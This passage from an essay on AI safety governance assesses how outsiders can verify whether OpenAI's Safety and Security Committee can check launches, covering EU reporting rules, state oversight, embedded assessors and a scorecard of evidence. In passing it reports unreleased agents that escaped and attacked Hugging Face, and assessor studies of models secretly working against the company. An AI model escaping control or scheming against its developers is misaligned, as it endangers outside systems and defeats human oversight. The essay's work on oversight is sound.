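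The EU code is more demanding, but companies can choose not to follow it and show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls.

A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model launches. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgment, and how it decided to go ahead. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so officials can read some of the evidence. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, but it must still explain the decision in an interim version.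 EU officials could therefore learn whether a committee approved a launch, though usually not in time to influence it.

The code also describes one way of assigning responsibility that it treats as sufficient. Under this arrangement, a board committee or another independent body oversees risk, an executive who doesn't run research or products monitors it, and someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the system works. Directors must oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This comes close to listing the conditions a safety committee needs, but the phrase "another independent body" gives companies a lot of freedom in choosing who oversees risk.

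In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI names the board of its Irish subsidiary as the body that oversees risk for EU purposes. The framework mentions the Safety and Security Committee only as a recipient of material updates to the framework, "for oversight". An EU official who asked which directors oversee OpenAI's risks might therefore be given the names of directors who can't halt a release.

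### What state officials and investors can learn

California's attorney general is probably the outsider best placed to check OpenAI's committee. The memorandum guarantees the attorney general meetings and documents. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Not For Private Gain's *November update* explains that the terms define "safety and security issues" to include everything that members of the committee do and decide, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the committee's work falls outside the state's oversight.

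The public sees almost none of this, because the frequency and content of the meetings are not disclosed. An investigation could reveal more. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, notes that the California attorney general's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident. Investigators could find out who told the committee about the escaped agents, and when.

The memorandum also requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had published none when the coalition Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026. The first was due around the end of October, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI met that date. The coalition wants the report to give the committee's staff numbers and budget, list when the committee used its powers, and disclose whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The memorandum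 doesn't require any of these details, so a report on medical grants and free ChatGPT accounts might be enough to comply.

A share offering would put OpenAI under stricter rules, because investors can sue over material falsehoods in the offering documents. US companies must usually file their material contracts with the SEC when they go public. The contract that gives the committee its approval right would probably qualify, since it lets an outside body stop the company's most important products. OpenAI could black out details that are both immaterial and confidential, but outsiders might still be able to read what the committee can veto.

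After a listing, Item 407 would cover the company's audit committee, which Not For Private Gain can't currently confirm exists. The rule would also require the company to describe how its board oversees risk. But the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, which won't be listed, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to disclose that committee's meetings or attendance.

### Assessors inside the companies

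Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR would get access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and argues that its programme doesn't live up to the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree.

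OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. As Mowshowitz describes the agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against the company. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an outside check.

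OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule protects the company from rumours, but it can also keep out facts that only staff know, which are the most likely to be missing from a committee's papers.

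Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that begins in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

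The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to the committee. Members will therefore get a report from an outside group that managers can't edit first. But they still won't control Transluce the way an audit committee controls its auditor, because OpenAI decides what Transluce can see and whether to bring it back.

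None of these assignments, as OpenAI and the assessors describe them, includes checking the committee itself. Adding that check would take fairly little work. An assessor who already has the testing team's results could compare them with the papers that committee members received and report whether anything important was missing, without having to publish any test results.

### Six months to learn whether the committee had used its power

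In November 2025, days after California and Delaware made the committee central to their agreements with OpenAI, a reporter asked Zico Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or restricted a release. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most...*). The public learned about the two formal delays in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

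No disclosure rule required that answer, and if Musk had settled the case, the public might still not know it. The answer made OpenAI look better, so the company apparently wasn't withholding it to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI seems to keep everything the committee does secret by default.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because members may argue more freely in private and a rival could profit from knowing that a particular model had failed a test. But neither reason applies to a yearly count of delays that names no models. Publishing more might also improve the committee's decisions, as openness did in the earlier experiment on share ownership.

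In the same interview, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that there was reason for cautious optimism, particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. Outsiders could later check whether it had done so. Ten months later, Calvin co-signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence of such staff.

### What a clean record proves

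If a company does publish its committee's decisions, and they show 20 launches and no objections, the committee may still be willing to object. A committee with a 10% chance of objecting to each launch would approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

The table shows the same calculation for committees that object less often. The last column gives the number of launches at which the chance that the committee approves every one falls below 5%.

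| Chance of objecting to each launch | Chance of approving 20 in a row | Launches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |

At one major release every 110 days, the pace that Gomez and colleagues cite, 29 launches would take almost nine years.

A record with no objections is still some evidence that a committee never objects. An outsider who starts out thinking it equally likely that the committee never objects or that it objects to 10% of launches should be 89% confident after 20 approvals that it never objects. But if managers at a well-run company fix most problems before the committee meets, a good committee might object to only 2% of launches. The same record should then raise the outsider's confidence only from 50% to 60%. Nobody knows which rate to expect from a good safety committee, so outsiders can learn very little from the record alone.

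Outsiders would learn much more if they knew which launches were difficult. In the earlier release example, the test flags 17% of models, or about three in 20. A committee that delays four out of five flagged models would approve three flagged models in a row less than 1% of the time. Three approvals of flagged models are therefore stronger evidence of a weak committee than 20 approvals of models whose test results are unknown.

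A company could therefore publish, for each launch, whether any test result crossed a threshold and what the committee did. It could still cheat by setting thresholds so high that no result ever crosses them, so outsiders would also need to see the thresholds and know when the committee approved them.

### Signs to look for and how to fake them

The next table gives an observable sign for each of the conditions in the previous section.

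| Condition | Observable sign | Who can check it | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a launch | The legal text, and a dated list of delays | Anyone, if published; otherwise the attorneys general | Have the committee "order" delays that engineers needed anyway |
| Approval before launch | A recorded approval dated before each launch | An auditor or regulator | Call a new model a minor update |
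| Secure seats | Fixed terms, published removal rules and reasons for departures | Anyone, if published | Press a member to resign "for personal reasons" |
| Independence | Members' jobs, investments and social ties | Anyone for jobs; mainly officials for investments; researchers, roughly, for friendships | Replace business ties with social ones |
| Expertise | Biographies that name tests the members designed or ran | Anyone who knows the field | Call a former executive an AI expert |
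| Standing | A known case in which members opposed a chief executive and prevailed | Journalists and researchers | Recruit famous people who rarely object |
| Full and early results | The date members received results, compared with the date managers chose for the launch | An auditor who sees both sets of papers | Bury the worst result in 2,000 pages |
| A source managers don't control | Private meetings with safety staff, or analysts on the committee's payroll | Staff, assessors and officials | Coach the staff first, or lend the committee company employees |
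| Reach before launch | Containment rules the committee approved, and a log of breaches reported to it | Regulators and incident investigators | Report only breaches that are about to become public |

The most reliable signs require two people with different interests to agree. A company can easily announce that its committee saw all the results, but it is harder to get the head of testing, an outside assessor and the committee's chair each to sign a list of the results they saw, because a missing item would expose at least one of them. Similarly, auditors must tell audit committees about disagreements with managers.

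Friendship is the hardest condition to verify, although it has the best research evidence behind it. A database can show that two people belong to the same club, but not that they speak every week. Having committee members sign a declaration of their friendships would at least make lying risky. The declaration should go to a regulator or assessor who can act on it, because the earlier experiment suggests that merely publishing a friendship may backfire.

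### OpenAI's committee in December 2026

When Paul Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The table applies that standard to the committee. "Shown" means public evidence supports the item, "contradicted" means public evidence points against it, and "unknown" means outsiders can't tell.

| Item | Mark | Basis |
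|---|---|---|
| Can stop a launch | Shown | The California memorandum and Kolter's testimony |
| Hears of every launch in time | Unknown | No public list of the launches it reviewed |
| Must approve each launch first | Unknown | The contract is unpublished |
| Members have secure seats | Unknown | The removal rules are unpublished |
| Most members don't work for OpenAI | Shown | Published membership |
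| Most members own no OpenAI shares and aren't friends of the chief executive | Unknown | No published declarations |
| No member has a stake in a major supplier | Contradicted | Adam D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras |
| Two members have designed or run model tests | Shown | Kolter's and Christiano's careers |
| Experts have the standing to oppose the chief executive | Unknown | No known case of a refusal the chief executive resisted |
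| Gets full results early | Unknown | Company leaders give the main briefings |
| Staff can report concerns directly to it | Contradicted on paper | OpenAI's policy on raising concerns |
| Has its own analysts | Unknown | No public evidence of any |
| Gets an outside report that managers can't edit | Shown for one pilot | Transluce's terms |
| Can halt training or internal use | Unknown | The contract is unpublished |

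The supplier stake also became public through Musk's lawsuit. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and D'Angelo, Altman and Greg Brockman personally own part of Cerebras. The scorecard doesn't give the size of D'Angelo's stake. It may be too small to affect a decision, and one member can't outvote the rest. But D'Angelo could lose money if a long delay reduced OpenAI's need for chips. An outsider who read only OpenAI's list of committee members would not have known about the stake.

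OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff raise a safety concern with colleagues, with the compliance team or through an anonymous line that the same team manages. Compliance staff then consult experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, to an internal advisory group or to the committee "as appropriate". They may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. The policy bans retaliation and lets staff go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. But it doesn't list the committee among the places where staff can take a concern directly. The table marks the item as contradicted only on paper because committee members may still meet safety staff privately.

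The policy also describes the committee as part of "the Company's Board of Directors", although the memorandum had placed it under the nonprofit's board less than three months earlier. This is probably a drafting slip, but an employee who relied on OpenAI's policy to work out who is independent of the company's managers would get the wrong answer.

Expertise is the easiest condition for outsiders to verify, because researchers publish their work. Kolter has studied ways to make language models ignore their safeguards. Christiano founded the research centre where METR began, and the centre's team tested GPT-4 before launch. His link to METR is also a possible conflict of interest, because METR is now one of OpenAI's assessors and he may find it awkward to question its findings.

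OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* names one model, o1, whose safety assessment the committee examined in 2024. It also promises the committee regular reports on later models. If the committee received those reports, OpenAI could publish their dates without revealing anything about the models.

Many of the unknowns are about the contents of documents that already exist. The contract would probably show whether launches need the committee's approval and whether its veto covers training and internal use. The board resolution that defines the committee's authority might show how members can lose their seats. OpenAI could publish both without revealing a trade secret, and either attorney general could ask it to.
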